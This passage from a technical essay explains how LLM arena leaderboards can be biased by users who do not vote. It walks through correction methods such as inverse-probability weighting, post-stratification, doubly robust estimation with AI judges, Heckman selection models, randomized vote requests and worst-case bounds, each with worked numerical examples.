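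Some evidence suggests that the kind of prompt affects whether users vote. Chen and colleagues examined 6,898 Compar:IA conversations in which at least one of the two models had already answered the same opening prompt within the previous two days. Many of these prompts were short questions that many visitors asked in identical words, such as what the capital of France is. About 23% of these conversations ended in a final vote, compared with 36% in the larger dataset. The smaller group covers only two months, so the period may explain some of the gap.

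If the topics differ, the operator can reweight the votes, as in the earlier coding example. Matching topics do not rule out selective voting, because broad labels can hide differences within a category and a simple classifier may fail to place many prompts. The keyword rules in *What Wins a Vote?* left about a third of prompts under "other". Even perfect labels would not show the response ratio within a topic.

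### Step 5: recompute the ranking without filters

Arenas discard some of the votes they receive, which is a second round of selection. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked visitors to compare language models that AI agents had trained. They counted a vote only if the visitor had had time to read both answers, and they excluded every vote from browsers whose votes mostly failed this test. They also removed votes they considered noisy. In ordinary battles, they kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes in the first stage, removing 23%, and 1,319 of 1,444 in the second, removing 9%.

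A rule about reading time can affect votes on long answers more than votes on short ones. Someone who votes after 20 seconds may pass when both answers are short and fail when one is long. A visitor who sees at once that a long answer is wrong has no reason to read the rest, but the rule may discard that vote. Suppose it removes 10% of the votes against a model that writes long answers and 5% of the votes for it. The remaining votes then have an additional response ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the model's score by 9 rating points.

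An operator can measure this effect exactly, because the people whose votes the site removed still gave a verdict. For each pair of models i and j, the operator divides the fraction of votes for i that the site kept by the fraction of votes for j that it kept. Refitting the ranking with all the votes, and then with each filter switched off in turn, shows which models each filter moves. In the first stage of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Comparing this figure with the longer answer's share of the removed votes would show whether the reading-time rule contributed to it.

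Some exclusions are meant to change the target population. Huang and colleagues left out battles in which the models could search the web, because they wanted to rank ordinary chat answers. Only 795 first-stage votes entered the ratings, fewer than half of those cast.

If a model rises when the operator removes a filter, the filter may have treated it unfairly, or it may have correctly blocked bots that voted for the model. The recalculation shows how much the ranking depends on the filter but not which version is right. Readers can judge this better if they know how many votes each rule removed. An arena that adds a rule should also apply it to old votes. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), a design for an arena that compares computer-operating agents, does this by refitting the ranking from all admissible votes at regular intervals.

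### Careless votes

Many filters are meant to catch people who vote without thinking. Careless votes narrow the measured gap between two models, but with enough votes the better model still comes out ahead. When people skip votes selectively, the worse model can come out ahead. For example, if 10% of votes on a pair are random, a true win rate of 58% becomes 57.2%, and the gap shrinks from 56 rating points to 50.

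Researchers examined careless voting before they paid much attention to silent users. In their 2024 paper *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal took about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models and replaced some of them with random ones. When they replaced 10%, one of their three test models rose from 39th place to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. Random votes don't favour any model, so the opposite movements probably reflect close scores and limited data, since the three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles. The simulation showed that the ranks were fragile, but the researchers had no way to estimate how common careless voting was.

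A single careless vote is hard to recognise because sensible people often disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed students unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, and the students' agreement was often little better than chance. The researchers suggested looking at users instead of individual votes, because over many battles a careful user's votes should produce a ranking that resembles other people's. This method cannot identify careless visitors who vote only once or twice.

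Some arenas insert test battles in which one answer is obviously better. Visitors to RSI Arena passed 100 of 102 such tests in the first stage and 161 of 167 in the second. However, one of the two answers in each test was off-topic, which people can notice without reading closely.

Comparing users with experts is a more demanding test. Chou and colleagues had three experts judge 100 battles. Excluding ties, users agreed with the experts 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. The equivalent rate of agreement between users and experts in *Search Arena* was 68%, also from 100 examples.

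These figures allow a rough estimate of careless voting. If careless voters match an expert half the time, and careful voters match one as often as another expert would, then an agreement rate of 72% implies that about 19% of votes were careless. Because the sample had only 100 battles, the true share could be anywhere from zero to about half. Both studies checked only votes that users chose to cast, so even perfect agreement with experts would not establish whether users who didn't vote preferred the same models.

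## Weighting votes to match a target population

An operator who knows that some kinds of battle are less likely to end in a vote can give the votes from those battles more weight. This corrects the ranking if the missing votes are ignorable, meaning that voters and non-voters with the same recorded characteristics would have voted the same way on average.

### Weighting each vote

*Inverse-probability weighting* counts each vote in inverse proportion to its estimated chance of having been cast. Let x stand for everything the site records about a battle, and let e(x) be the chance that such a battle ends in a vote. The operator looks for the scores that maximise

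Σ [1 / e(x)] × ln P(winner beats loser)

where the sum runs over all votes and P is the Bradley–Terry probability. If the vote rate is 10%, each vote has a weight of 10, because it stands for itself and for nine silent battles of the same kind. If the site draws some pairs of models more often than others, the operator also divides by the chance of drawing the pair, as Arena already does.

In the earlier coding example, 10,000 battles yield 500 votes on code, where 10% of battles get a vote, and 1,000 votes on other topics, where 20% do. Weighting each code vote by 10 and each of the other votes by 5 brings both groups to 5,000. Model i won 300 of the code votes and 400 of the others, which become 3,000 and 2,000 after weighting. This is half of the weighted total, so the two models are tied, whereas the raw votes put model i 23 rating points behind.

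The operator can estimate e(x) from the log, which records whether each battle ended in a vote. With a few categories, the operator can use the vote rate in each one. With many characteristics, a logistic regression can predict whether a battle ended in a vote from the prompt's language and topic, the time of day, the pair of models and the features of the two answers. A public file that contains only votes is not enough to estimate e(x), because both methods also need the battles that ended without a vote.

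Features of the answers can matter a lot. In the earlier example of a model that refused 5% of prompts, half of the users who saw a refusal left without voting. If the log marks refusals, the estimated vote rate after a refusal is 50%, so each of those votes counts twice. The 2.5 votes against the model in every 100 battles become 5, and its deficit grows from 9 points to the correct 17. The correction works because the users who left had the same opinion as those who stayed.

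A weight that depends only on the pair of models multiplies the votes for both by the same number, so it cannot change either model's share of the votes between them. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* uses such a weight, the inverse of each pair's share of the recorded votes.

A method for shopping data has the same limit. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) studied 311,089 purchases by 23,721 customers of an online wine retailer in Taiwan. If a customer had bought one category of wine but not another, they counted this as a preference for the first. But the customer may never have noticed the second, so comparisons between popular wines are overrepresented. To correct for this, they estimated each wine's chance of being noticed from its characteristics, multiplied the chances for the two wines to get the chance of observing the comparison,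 and weighted the comparison by the inverse. For example, if one wine has a 50% chance of being noticed and the other has a 10% chance, the comparison has a 5% chance of being observed and gets a weight of 20.

The researchers' recommendations predicted purchases held back for testing better than a list of popular wines did, though this does not show how much the weights contributed. An arena knows how often it shows each model, but it has to estimate whether the user then votes, which depends on the user, the prompt and the answers. The calculation also extends to users who do not return for later battles, but it works poorly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where the decision to respond depends heavily on the user's opinion.

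### Users who almost never vote

Every kind of user in the target population needs some chance of voting. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 battles take place on phones, and phone users vote in only 0.5% of them. Those 10 votes each get a weight of 200, and together they determine a fifth of the result. If one of those votes had gone the other way, the overall win rate would change by two percentage points, or about 14 rating points.

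Operators can cap the largest weights, which makes the result more stable but brings back some of the bias. If phone users never vote, weighting can't represent them. Operators have to either assume that phone users have the same preferences as another group, or leave them out of the target population and tell readers so.

### Averaging groups by their share of the population

*Post-stratification* estimates the result within each group of users and then averages the groups by their share of the target population:

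adjusted win rate = Σ (group's share of the target population) × (win rate in the group)

Weighting requires only each voter's group and each group's share of the target population. Those shares might come from a census or a company's customer records. Because weighting needs no record of users who didn't vote, it can also correct for people who never visited the site, provided that voters in each group agree on average with the rest of their group.

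Suppose 80% of an arena's volunteers are under 35, but only 30% of the target population is. The two age groups cast 1,000 votes on models A and B as follows.

| Age group | Votes | Share of votes | Share of target population | Weight per vote | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 800 | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 60% |
| 35 and over | 200 | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 45% |

Model A wins 57% of the raw votes, a lead of 49 rating points. After weighting, its share is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45% = 49.5%, which puts it about 3 points behind.

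The adjustment reduces precision because 200 older voters now determine 70% of the result. Statistician Leslie Kish's common measure of this loss divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²), or about 390, so the 1,000 votes are as informative as 390 votes from a sample with the right mix of ages. The 95% interval for A's adjusted share runs from about 45% to 54%. The votes therefore give no good reason to think that A leads in the target population, but they don't establish that B leads either. Establishing that B leads would take about 97,000 votes with the same mix of volunteers.

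### Small groups

Dividing users by several characteristics soon leaves some groups with few votes. Pollsters handle this with multilevel regression and post-stratification. The method, as *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026) describes it, fits a regression that predicts each person's answer from their characteristics, pulls the estimates for categories with little data towards the average, and weights the predictions by population counts.

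Suppose a model wins 55% of votes overall, and its true win rate typically differs between groups by about five percentage points. In a group where it won 8 votes out of 10, the multilevel estimate would be about 57%, because ten votes are weak evidence. In a group where it won 800 out of 1,000, the estimate would be about 78%. Pulling the estimates towards the average adds a small bias but greatly reduces noise.

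*Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) cites research by Prosser and Mellon which found that the choice of characteristics usually matters more than the choice of regression. However, *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026) points out that in American elections, a model fitted to survey respondents estimates the Republican share among respondents with a district's demographic make-up, which may differ from the share among the district's voters.

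### HUMAINE: a census-weighted ranking

Researchers at Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, ranked language models this way in a project named HUMAINE. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models, and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models side by side for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities such as communication style. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same text repeatedly, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of participants.

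The researchers recruited from 22 overlapping groups, or strata. Each country had three age groups and four ethnic groups, and the United States had three political groups while Britain had five. Crossing these characteristics would give 96 kinds of person, and 28 models form 378 pairs, which makes more than 36,000 combinations. The study collected 119,890 judgements, but at five per conversation these came from only about 24,000 conversations.

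The statistical model therefore gives each language model one overall strength, θ, and a separate adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. Model i's advantage over model j for a particular participant is

η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (u_i − u_j) / √3

where u_i is the sum of i's adjustments for that participant's three groups. The chances of a win, a tie and a loss are in the ratio e^η : ν : e^−η, and the number ν sets how common ties are. This is Davidson's model of ties with group adjustments added. The fit pulls the adjustments towards zero unless the votes support them. To describe the whole population, the researchers then average each model's adjustments by the groups' census shares and add the result to θ.

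Because the adjustments are added together, this calculation needs the share of each age group and each ethnic group, but not the number of people in every combination. Adding them assumes that age changes someone's preferences by the same amount whatever their politics. The political shares must come from a source other than the census, because neither country's census includes a question about party.

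Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth. Prolific's *Product Updates* later reported nearly 27,000 evaluators and 29 models.

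### How much of the shift is noise?

Some of these rank shifts would appear even if all groups had the same preferences. The average ignores the direction of each shift, so random errors raise it instead of canceling out. Each stratum had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, and a typical model appeared in about 130 to 190 of them. With that many comparisons, the standard error of a model's win rate within the stratum is about four percentage points, or 24 to 29 rating points. The multilevel fit reduces this error, but many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so even a small error can move one of them several places.

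Comparing the three characteristics gives a rough check on how much of each shift is noise. Their groups are about the same size, so noise alone should produce roughly similar shifts for all three. The shift of 2.8 places for age is about twice as large as the others, which suggests that a good part of it is real. Magistral Medium's decline with age in both countries also supports this. The shift of 1.3 places for ethnicity could be mostly noise. However, subtracting it from the age shift would not give the real effect of age, because the fit suppresses noise more strongly where groups seem to agree.

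Petrova and colleagues released their data, so anyone could measure the noise directly by repeatedly shuffling the age labels among participants, refitting the model and recording the average rank shift. The shuffled labels carry no information about preferences, so only the amount by which the shift with the real labels exceeds these shifts would reflect real differences between age groups.

### A paid panel is self-selected too

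Paying participants for completed comparisons prevents many of the missing votes seen in ordinary battles, but participants still chose to join Prolific and accept this study. Census weights can correct the panel's mix of ages, but not the differences between older people who do paid online studies and other older people, who may be less comfortable with computers. If these two groups prefer different models, giving more weight to the older participants could increase the error.

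The census describes all residents, but a company may want to know what its own customers prefer. The weights also don't change the mix of prompts. Information seeking made up 71.5% of HUMAINE conversations and technical assistance only 2.4%, so a software company would learn little from the ranking even if the panel matched its customers in age.

### What an anonymous arena can use

An arena that does not ask visitors who they are can still weight votes by information it records for every battle, such as the prompt's language and topic. In *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped users in Arena's public data by prompt language, the only characteristic they had for defining groups. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would favour different models. For the five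 most disputed pairs, this happened 42% to 47% of the time, mostly because users writing in English favoured a different model from users writing in languages such as Chinese, Polish and Russian. Among users writing in languages other than English, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more popular than Claude Opus 4 Thinking, the stronger model overall.

These percentages may partly reflect chance. If two models were equally good in every language, luck would decide the majority in each small sample, and two groups would disagree about half the time. Luck is also most likely to have contributed to the five most disputed pairs, because they were selected from hundreds. The size of the majority in each language is better evidence than which model it favors.

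*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* fitted separate rankings for languages and language families, using a dataset that covers 116 languages and 52 models. Within single language families, the top five models globally ranked 5 to 14 places away from their global positions on average, and Grok 4 ranked last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. The gaps between models were far wider within languages than in the global ranking, which the paper takes as evidence that speakers of the same language agree with each other.

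Part of that result is probably an artefact of small groups. The analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes. Ranking 52 models involves 51 independent score gaps, so a ranking can fit almost any 50 votes by making the gaps very wide. The paper then tested each ranking on the same votes used to fit it. Grouping votes at random produced narrower gaps than grouping them by language, which suggests a real effect if the random groups were equally small. Fitting a multilevel model that pulls languages with few votes towards the global ranking, and testing it on held-out votes, would give a better estimate.

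Language is also a poor proxy for the person voting. Someone in Warsaw may write in English for work and Polish at home, and one user may have cast many of the votes in a rarely used language. An operator who weights by language corrects the mix of languages but learns nothing about the ages or occupations of the people who wrote the prompts.

Even with well-defined groups, the result depends on the weights. If Polish speakers and English speakers disagree about two models, the winner may change when the assumed share of Polish prompts rises from 5% to 10%. Operators can show this by publishing the ranking under several plausible target populations.

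### Adding verdicts from an AI judge

An operator can also ask an AI judge, a language model that reads both answers and picks the better one, for a verdict on every battle, including the silent ones. *Doubly robust estimation* combines these predictions with weighted votes:

estimated win rate = average of m(x) + average of [V / e(x)] × (y − m(x))

Both averages run over all battles. Here m(x) is the predicted chance that the user prefers model i, y is 1 if the user prefers i and 0 otherwise, and V is 1 if the user voted and 0 if not. The first term is the estimate from the predictions alone. The second term takes the prediction errors in battles with a vote and weights them to represent all battles.

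The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is correct if either the predictions or the vote chances are correct. In the coding example, model i's true win rate is 60% on code and 40% elsewhere, or 50% overall. Suppose the judge predicts 70% on code and 40% elsewhere, an average of 55%. With correct weights, code gets half the weight, so the judge's 10-point error on code leads to a correction of −5 points, which brings the estimate back to 50%. Without weights, code counts only for its share of the votes, which is a third, so the correction is −3.3 points and the estimate is 51.7%. If the predictions had been right on both topics, the correction would have averaged zero with or without weights.

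Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the method on average ratings of chatbot answers. They asked AI judges to rate answers as people with particular characteristics would, and used these "persona" ratings to help predict human ones. They deliberately removed some ratings and changed the mix of raters and conversations. In data based on real human ratings of safety, on a four-point scale, the plain average was off by 0.10 and the best doubly robust version by 0.02. The plain average's 95% intervals never contained the true value, while the doubly robust ones contained it 86% of the time, short of the intended 95%.

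Weighting alone did worse than no correction, with an error of 0.17. In a second test, where GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings on a 100-point scale, the error was 25.5 points with weighting alone, 1.3 with the plain average and 0.5 with the doubly robust method. Text has so many features that the estimated chances can be very small and inaccurate, and dividing by them magnifies the mistakes. The best version avoided this division by estimating the weights directly. An operator should therefore be wary of weights based on the full text of a prompt and prefer a few broad categories with plenty of votes in each.

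The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics rate the same content alike, whether or not they appear in the human data. This assumption may fail for silent users, for example if people who like short answers tend to copy them and leave without voting. A judge calibrated on voters would then learn the voters' taste for longer answers and apply it to silent users too. The weights depend on the same assumption, so the predictions and the weights can both be wrong in the same direction.

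Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the choice of correction for a judge's errors matters when voters and silent users have different preferences. In the earlier example of 10,000 battles, 52.4% of voters but only 48.3% of silent users preferred model i. Suppose the judge picks i in 90% of battles where the user prefers i, and in 30% of battles where the user prefers j. It then picks i in 61.4% of voted battles, which is 9.0 points too high, and in 59.0% of silent ones. *Prediction-powered inference*, a popular method, subtracts the same 9.0 points from the silent battles' 59.0% and estimates that 50% of silent users prefer i, when the true figure is 48.3%.

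Lee and colleagues instead use a correction that epidemiologists devised for imperfect medical tests. With the judge's two rates, it gives (59.0% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 48.3%, which is the right answer. This method allows silence to depend on the verdict, but it requires the judge to recognise the preferences of voters and silent users equally well. If the judge picked i for only 80% of the silent users who preferred it, perhaps because they liked i's short answers, the same formula would give 40%. Checking the judge's accuracy on silent users requires obtaining some of their verdicts.

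An AI judge may also add little precision. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Arena battles, and after calibration on human votes, none gave a less noisy win rate than the same number of human votes alone. The best judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. The formula Lee and colleagues use implies that in an even contest, a judge with equal error rates for both verdicts must match the user about 85% of the time to improve on human votes alone. Judges may not reach that rate on open-ended prompts, since even the experts who judged image battles for Chou and colleagues agreed with each other only 77% of the time.

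### One score or several

Weighting produces the right average for a chosen population, but an average can hide disagreement. In the age example, model A's adjusted win rate of 49.5% makes the two models look about equally good, although younger users clearly prefer A and older users prefer B. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that people want such different things from language models that there may be no single score that describes their preferences.

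Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A ranking by majority preference puts a, b and c on top, which are the three models the minority likes least. In a second population, every pair of models gets the same result as in the first, but every user's favourite is one of the top three. An operator cannot tell the two populations apart from the totals for each pair, however many votes the arena collects, and needs several votes from the same user to do so.

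Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule that no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same model outside the top k to every model in the top k. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which exceeds the limit of one third, so f or a similar model should rank near the top. In a simulation based on Arena's data, the researchers assumed that users' preferences cluster by type of prompt. When users within each cluster were very alike, the Bradley–Terry ranking broke the rule for the top four and top five, but the researchers' own rankings did not. When users within a cluster varied widely, the Bradley–Terry ranking also satisfied the rule.

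The method must choose which models each user compares next, so an arena can't apply it to votes it has already collected. It also needs many comparisons per person, so on a site where most people vote only a few times, it would mainly represent those who vote often. The mathematical guarantee for choosing a top group allows roughly 16 times the 1/k limit. For groups smaller than 16, that exceeds 100% of users and the guarantee is uninformative, so the evidence that the method works for a top five comes from simulations.

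Khalaf and colleagues propose replacing the ranking with a set of models and a probability for each, chosen so that a random draw from the set does as well as possible in the group where it does worst. When they considered only the average Arena user, their method assigned all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Protecting the worst-served language group instead spread the probability over four models from different companies. On votes set aside for testing, the win rate rose for the worst-served groups and fell slightly for the best-served ones.

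*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* proposes publishing a few rankings side by side. At the same accuracy threshold, five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the single global ranking. But a vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it confidently enough, so a ranking with wide gaps and its exact reverse would together cover almost every vote, even if users had voted at random. A fairer test would be to assign each user to a ranking in advance, based on their language or earlier votes, and then check how well that ranking predicts their next vote.

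## Estimating and bounding what silent users would have said

When users' decisions to vote depend on which answer they preferred, weighting by topic or age cannot recover the missing verdicts. An operator can instead estimate them with a *selection model*, a joint model of who responds and what they would say, or calculate how different silent users would have to be from voters to change the ranking. Both methods can be illustrated with the earlier example of 10,000 battles, in which, ignoring ties, 2,200 ended in a vote for model i, 2,000 in a vote for model j, and 5,800 without a vote.

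### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman set out the best-known selection model in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977; final version 1979). He was studying women's wages but had wage data only for women who worked. Women with children may appear to earn less in such data even if children affect only which women take jobs. Heckman therefore jointly modelled the wage and the decision to work.

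For a battle, the same idea gives two equations:

user prefers i if d + u > 0

user votes if a + c × z + w > 0

Here d is the typical user's leaning towards model i, and u is how far this user departs from it. In the second equation, a is the general willingness to vote, z is something that changes that willingness, such as the size of the vote button, and c is the strength of its effect. w is everything else that makes this user keen or reluctant to vote. The model assumes that u and w follow normal distributions with a correlation of ρ. If ρ is zero, whether users vote is unrelated to which model they prefer. If ρ is positive, users who lean towards i are keener to vote, and i's recorded share is too high.

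Each battle ends in a vote for i, a vote for j or silence. The equations give a probability for each outcome, and a computer searches for the parameter values that make the whole log most probable. Like weighting, this method requires a log that includes the silent battles.

Without z, even a complete log cannot determine d, a and ρ, because it provides only two numbers for these three unknowns. If ρ is 0, model i's lead of 17 rating points is real. If ρ is 0.06, the models are equal, and if it is 0.13, model i is 17 points behind.

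The solution is a variable, z, that changes whether people vote but not which answer they prefer. Econometricians call the second condition an *exclusion restriction*, because z is excluded from the preference equation. If z takes two values, the log contains four numbers for estimating four unknowns.

Software will produce an answer without such a variable if the analyst puts, say, prompt length into both equations. If length has a straight-line effect in each, selective voting leaves a slight bend in the relationship between length and the recorded verdicts, and the software estimates ρ from that bend. But length might have a curved effect on preference, or the errors might not be normal, and either would produce a bend without any selective voting. According to the manual for Stata's *heckprobit*, a command that fits this model to yes-or-no outcomes, a model specified this way is "identified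 only by functional form". Without an assumed shape for the errors, the data generally allow only a range of answers, and *Selection Without Exclusion* (Honoré and Hu, 2020) shows how to narrow that range.

An excluded variable doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. In a Stata manual example, 59 of 95 families have a recorded outcome. The estimated correlation is −0.70, but its 95% interval runs from −0.999 to 0.96, almost the whole range of possible values.

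No published study appears to have fitted a selection model of this kind to arena votes. The closest is *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, which models the chance of observing each vote but assumes that votes are missing at random.

### A randomly varied request to vote

An arena can create the variable it needs by randomly varying how prominently it asks for a vote in each battle. Random assignment gives every version of the request the same mix of users, prompts and models. The request should appear only after both answers have finished, because an earlier one might make people read more carefully and change their verdicts.

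This experiment can first be used to test whether silence is related to the verdict. If it isn't, model i should win the same share of votes under every version. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to a Norwegian survey about the COVID-19 lockdown, which randomly offered people no payment, a low payment or a high one. Among participants offered nothing, 7.5% had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those offered the high payment. Since the offers could not have affected job losses, they must have changed which people answered.

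Suppose an arena tries three requests and gets these results for models i and j.

| Request | Vote rate | Model i's share of votes | Model i's share among the added voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 52.4% | – |
| Medium | 50% | 51.8% | 49.4% |
| Large | 60% | 51.2% | 48.2% |

The last column uses a formula from Dutz and colleagues. Out of every 100 battles, 20.96 end in a vote for i with the small request and 25.9 with the medium request. The medium request adds 10 votes per 100 battles, of which 4.94 (49.4%) are for i. This assumes that everyone who would vote after a small request would also vote after a larger one. The assumption fails if a pop-up drives away some willing voters.

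Model i's share falls by 0.6 percentage points each time the vote rate rises by 10 points. If this continued until everyone voted, its share would fall by another 2.4 points, to 48.8%. Model i would then be 8 rating points behind, although it leads under all three requests.

### How much depends on the straight line

The experiment provides no direct evidence about the 40% of users who stay silent even after the large request. If the straight line also holds for them, only 45.2% prefer model i, a lower share than in any group the arena has observed, but other assumptions give different winners.

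| Assumption about the remaining 40% | Share who prefer i | Model i's share among all users | Model i's lead (rating points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They resemble everyone who voted after the large request | 51.2% | 51.2% | 8 |
| They resemble the voters whom the large request added | 48.2% | 50.0% | 0 |
| The straight line continues | 45.2% | 48.8% | −8 |

Heckman's model, fitted to the three results, also gives 48.8%, as does a version that replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. This agreement is weak support for the estimate, because both models assume that preferences keep changing smoothly from the keenest voters to the most reluctant. For small effects and vote rates in this range, that assumption produces almost exactly a straight line.

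Chance also adds a lot of uncertainty. With 10,000 battles for each request, the 95% interval around 48.8% runs from about 44% to 54%, even if the line is straight. Narrowing the interval enough to exclude a tie would take about 167,000 battles per request, or half a million in total for this one pair. An arena could pool many pairs to estimate a common pattern, but it would have to assume that selective voting works similarly across them.

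The number of battles needed grows quickly if the requests have little effect. If the vote rate rose only from 40% to 42%, the estimate for all users would have a standard error of 33 percentage points with 10,000 battles per request. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) describes a survey of American voters that randomly varied an advance postcard, the study's title, the visibility of a prepaid payment and the position of the political questions. Together these had no clear effect on response, so the analysis used records of repeated contact attempts instead.

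### When the request attracts a particular verdict

The request must also affect supporters of both models in the same way. Suppose users like two models equally and vote in 40% of battles, whichever model they prefer. A larger request raises the vote rate to 60%, but its wording appeals to people with a complaint, and only 46% of the added voters prefer i. Model i's share of votes falls from 50% to 48.7%. Extending the straight line to all users then gives 46%, so the correction adds an error of 28 rating points to raw votes that had none.

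The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose equal numbers of users prefer models i and j, but 44% of i's supporters vote and only 40% of j's do. If a larger request to vote raises both rates by a quarter, to 55% and 50%, i receives 52.4% of the votes both before and after the change. An operator who saw the same share each time would wrongly conclude that users' decisions to vote were unrelated to which model they preferred, and that i's lead was real.

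These examples show why "the same way" needs a precise definition. Heckman's model assumes that a request adds the same amount to every user's underlying willingness to vote. Michael Bailey's *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (2025) uses a logistic version, in which the request multiplies everyone's odds of responding by the same factor. In the second example, the request multiplies supporters' vote rates equally but not their odds, and this small difference hides the bias completely.

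Bailey tested his approach on a 2019 survey of 3,573 American adults. Half received political questions in the usual way, and 61% of them answered. The other half could choose to discuss sports, films or health instead of politics, which lowered the response rate to 22%. Among all respondents, 77% were "absolutely certain" to vote in the coming election. Ordinary weighting reduced this to 75%, but Bailey's models put it at about 57%, closer to typical turnout in midterm elections. Bailey found little sign of selective response on approval of Donald Trump in the whole sample, but among white Midwesterners his models raised the estimate of Trump's approval from 43% to 58%.

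The turnout result is plausible because surveys usually exaggerate turnout, but the choice of topics may not satisfy Bailey's condition. Nearly all the missing people in the standard group never logged in, whereas in the other group, 711 of the 1,106 people who logged in chose a different topic. Interest in politics probably affects the choice of topic far more than the decision to log in, and it also affects voting. Part of the drop from 75% to 57% may therefore come from the unusual request. For an arena, a larger button with neutral wording would be easier to defend than an invitation to report a bad answer.

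### Non-voters who never notice the request

Dutz and colleagues used official records to check the Norwegian survey against the whole population. Raising the payment increased participation from 45.7% to 51.6%, but it also increased the bias. Before the lockdown, participants offered no payment earned 18% more than the population average, and those offered the high payment earned 30% more. A straight line through the employment rates of these two groups predicts that more than 100% of Norwegian adults had jobs, when the true figure was 57%.

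Dutz and colleagues explain this by dividing non-participants into those who saw the invitation and declined and those who never saw it. Payments recruited the first group and reminder emails recruited the second, and the two changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. A model that used both payments and reminders came closer to the truth than models that placed people on a single scale from keen to reluctant.

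An arena probably has similar groups, with some users who see the vote button and ignore it and others who copy an answer and close the page before noticing it. A reward for voting would affect only people who know about it, so the added votes may be poor evidence about the others. An operator could vary the reward and the visibility of the button separately. If the two changes move model i's share in different directions, it is unsafe to extrapolate to silent users with a single straight line.

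Researchers sometimes use a variable they did not randomise. *On Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonignorable Missing Data Using Instrumental Variables* (2023) studies a household survey in Botswana in which about 19% of the adults contacted had no final HIV result, mostly because they refused a test. It uses the interviewer's experience, which can affect whether someone agrees to a test but not whether they are infected. For an arena, a past redesign of the vote button might serve the same purpose. A redesign gives weaker evidence than an experiment because the models and the visitors may have changed at the same time.

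### Worst-case bounds

An operator who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate the lowest and highest results the silent users could produce. The economist Charles Manski developed such *worst-case bounds* in 1989. If all 5,800 silent users in the example preferred j, model i's true share would be 2,200 out of 10,000, or 22%. If they all preferred i, it would be 8,000, or 80%. These shares put model i somewhere between 220 rating points behind model j and 241 ahead.

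The distance between the two shares always equals the share of silent users, here 58 percentage points. Collecting more battles at the same vote rate doesn't reduce this distance, but raising the vote rate does. With the large request described above, 60% of users vote and the bounds run from 31% to 71%. Because the arena assigns requests at random, the bounds from every version of the request apply to the same population, and the operator can keep only the range they have in common. In the Norwegian survey, this narrowed the bounds on employment only slightly, from 30–83% to 34–83%.

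Worst-case bounds can almost never rank two leading models. In March 2026, Arena's first model beat its twentieth 58% of the time. To prove that more than half of all users preferred the first model, the site would need votes in over 86% of the battles between the two. For two models three rating points apart, it would need votes in more than 99%. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) narrows such bounds by following up with a random sample of the people who didn't respond.

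The extreme cases are also implausible, because 5,800 users with different needs are very unlikely to all prefer the same model. Limiting the response ratio gives a more useful range. If supporters of either model are at most 1.25 times as likely to vote as supporters of the other, model i's true position is between 22 points behind and 55 points ahead. If the limit is 1.1, model i is between level and 33 points ahead. The operator cannot determine the limit from the log, and so should publish results for several limits.

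### Tipping points

A *tipping-point analysis* calculates how much silent users' preferences would have to differ from voters' to overturn a conclusion. In the example, the two models tie if 5,000 of the 10,000 users prefer i. Among voters, 2,200 prefer i, so the other 2,800 must come from the 5,800 silent users. The lead therefore vanishes if 48.3% of silent users prefer i, which is 4.1 percentage points below the 52.4% among voters.

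For any pair, if v is the vote rate and s is the leading model's share of votes, the tipping point is

share of silent users who prefer the leader = (0.5 − v × s) / (1 − v)

An operator can express the same threshold as a response ratio. The lead disappears when that ratio equals the recorded odds, 2,200/2,000, or 1.1. This form is easier to apply across a leaderboard because it depends only on the gap in rating points.

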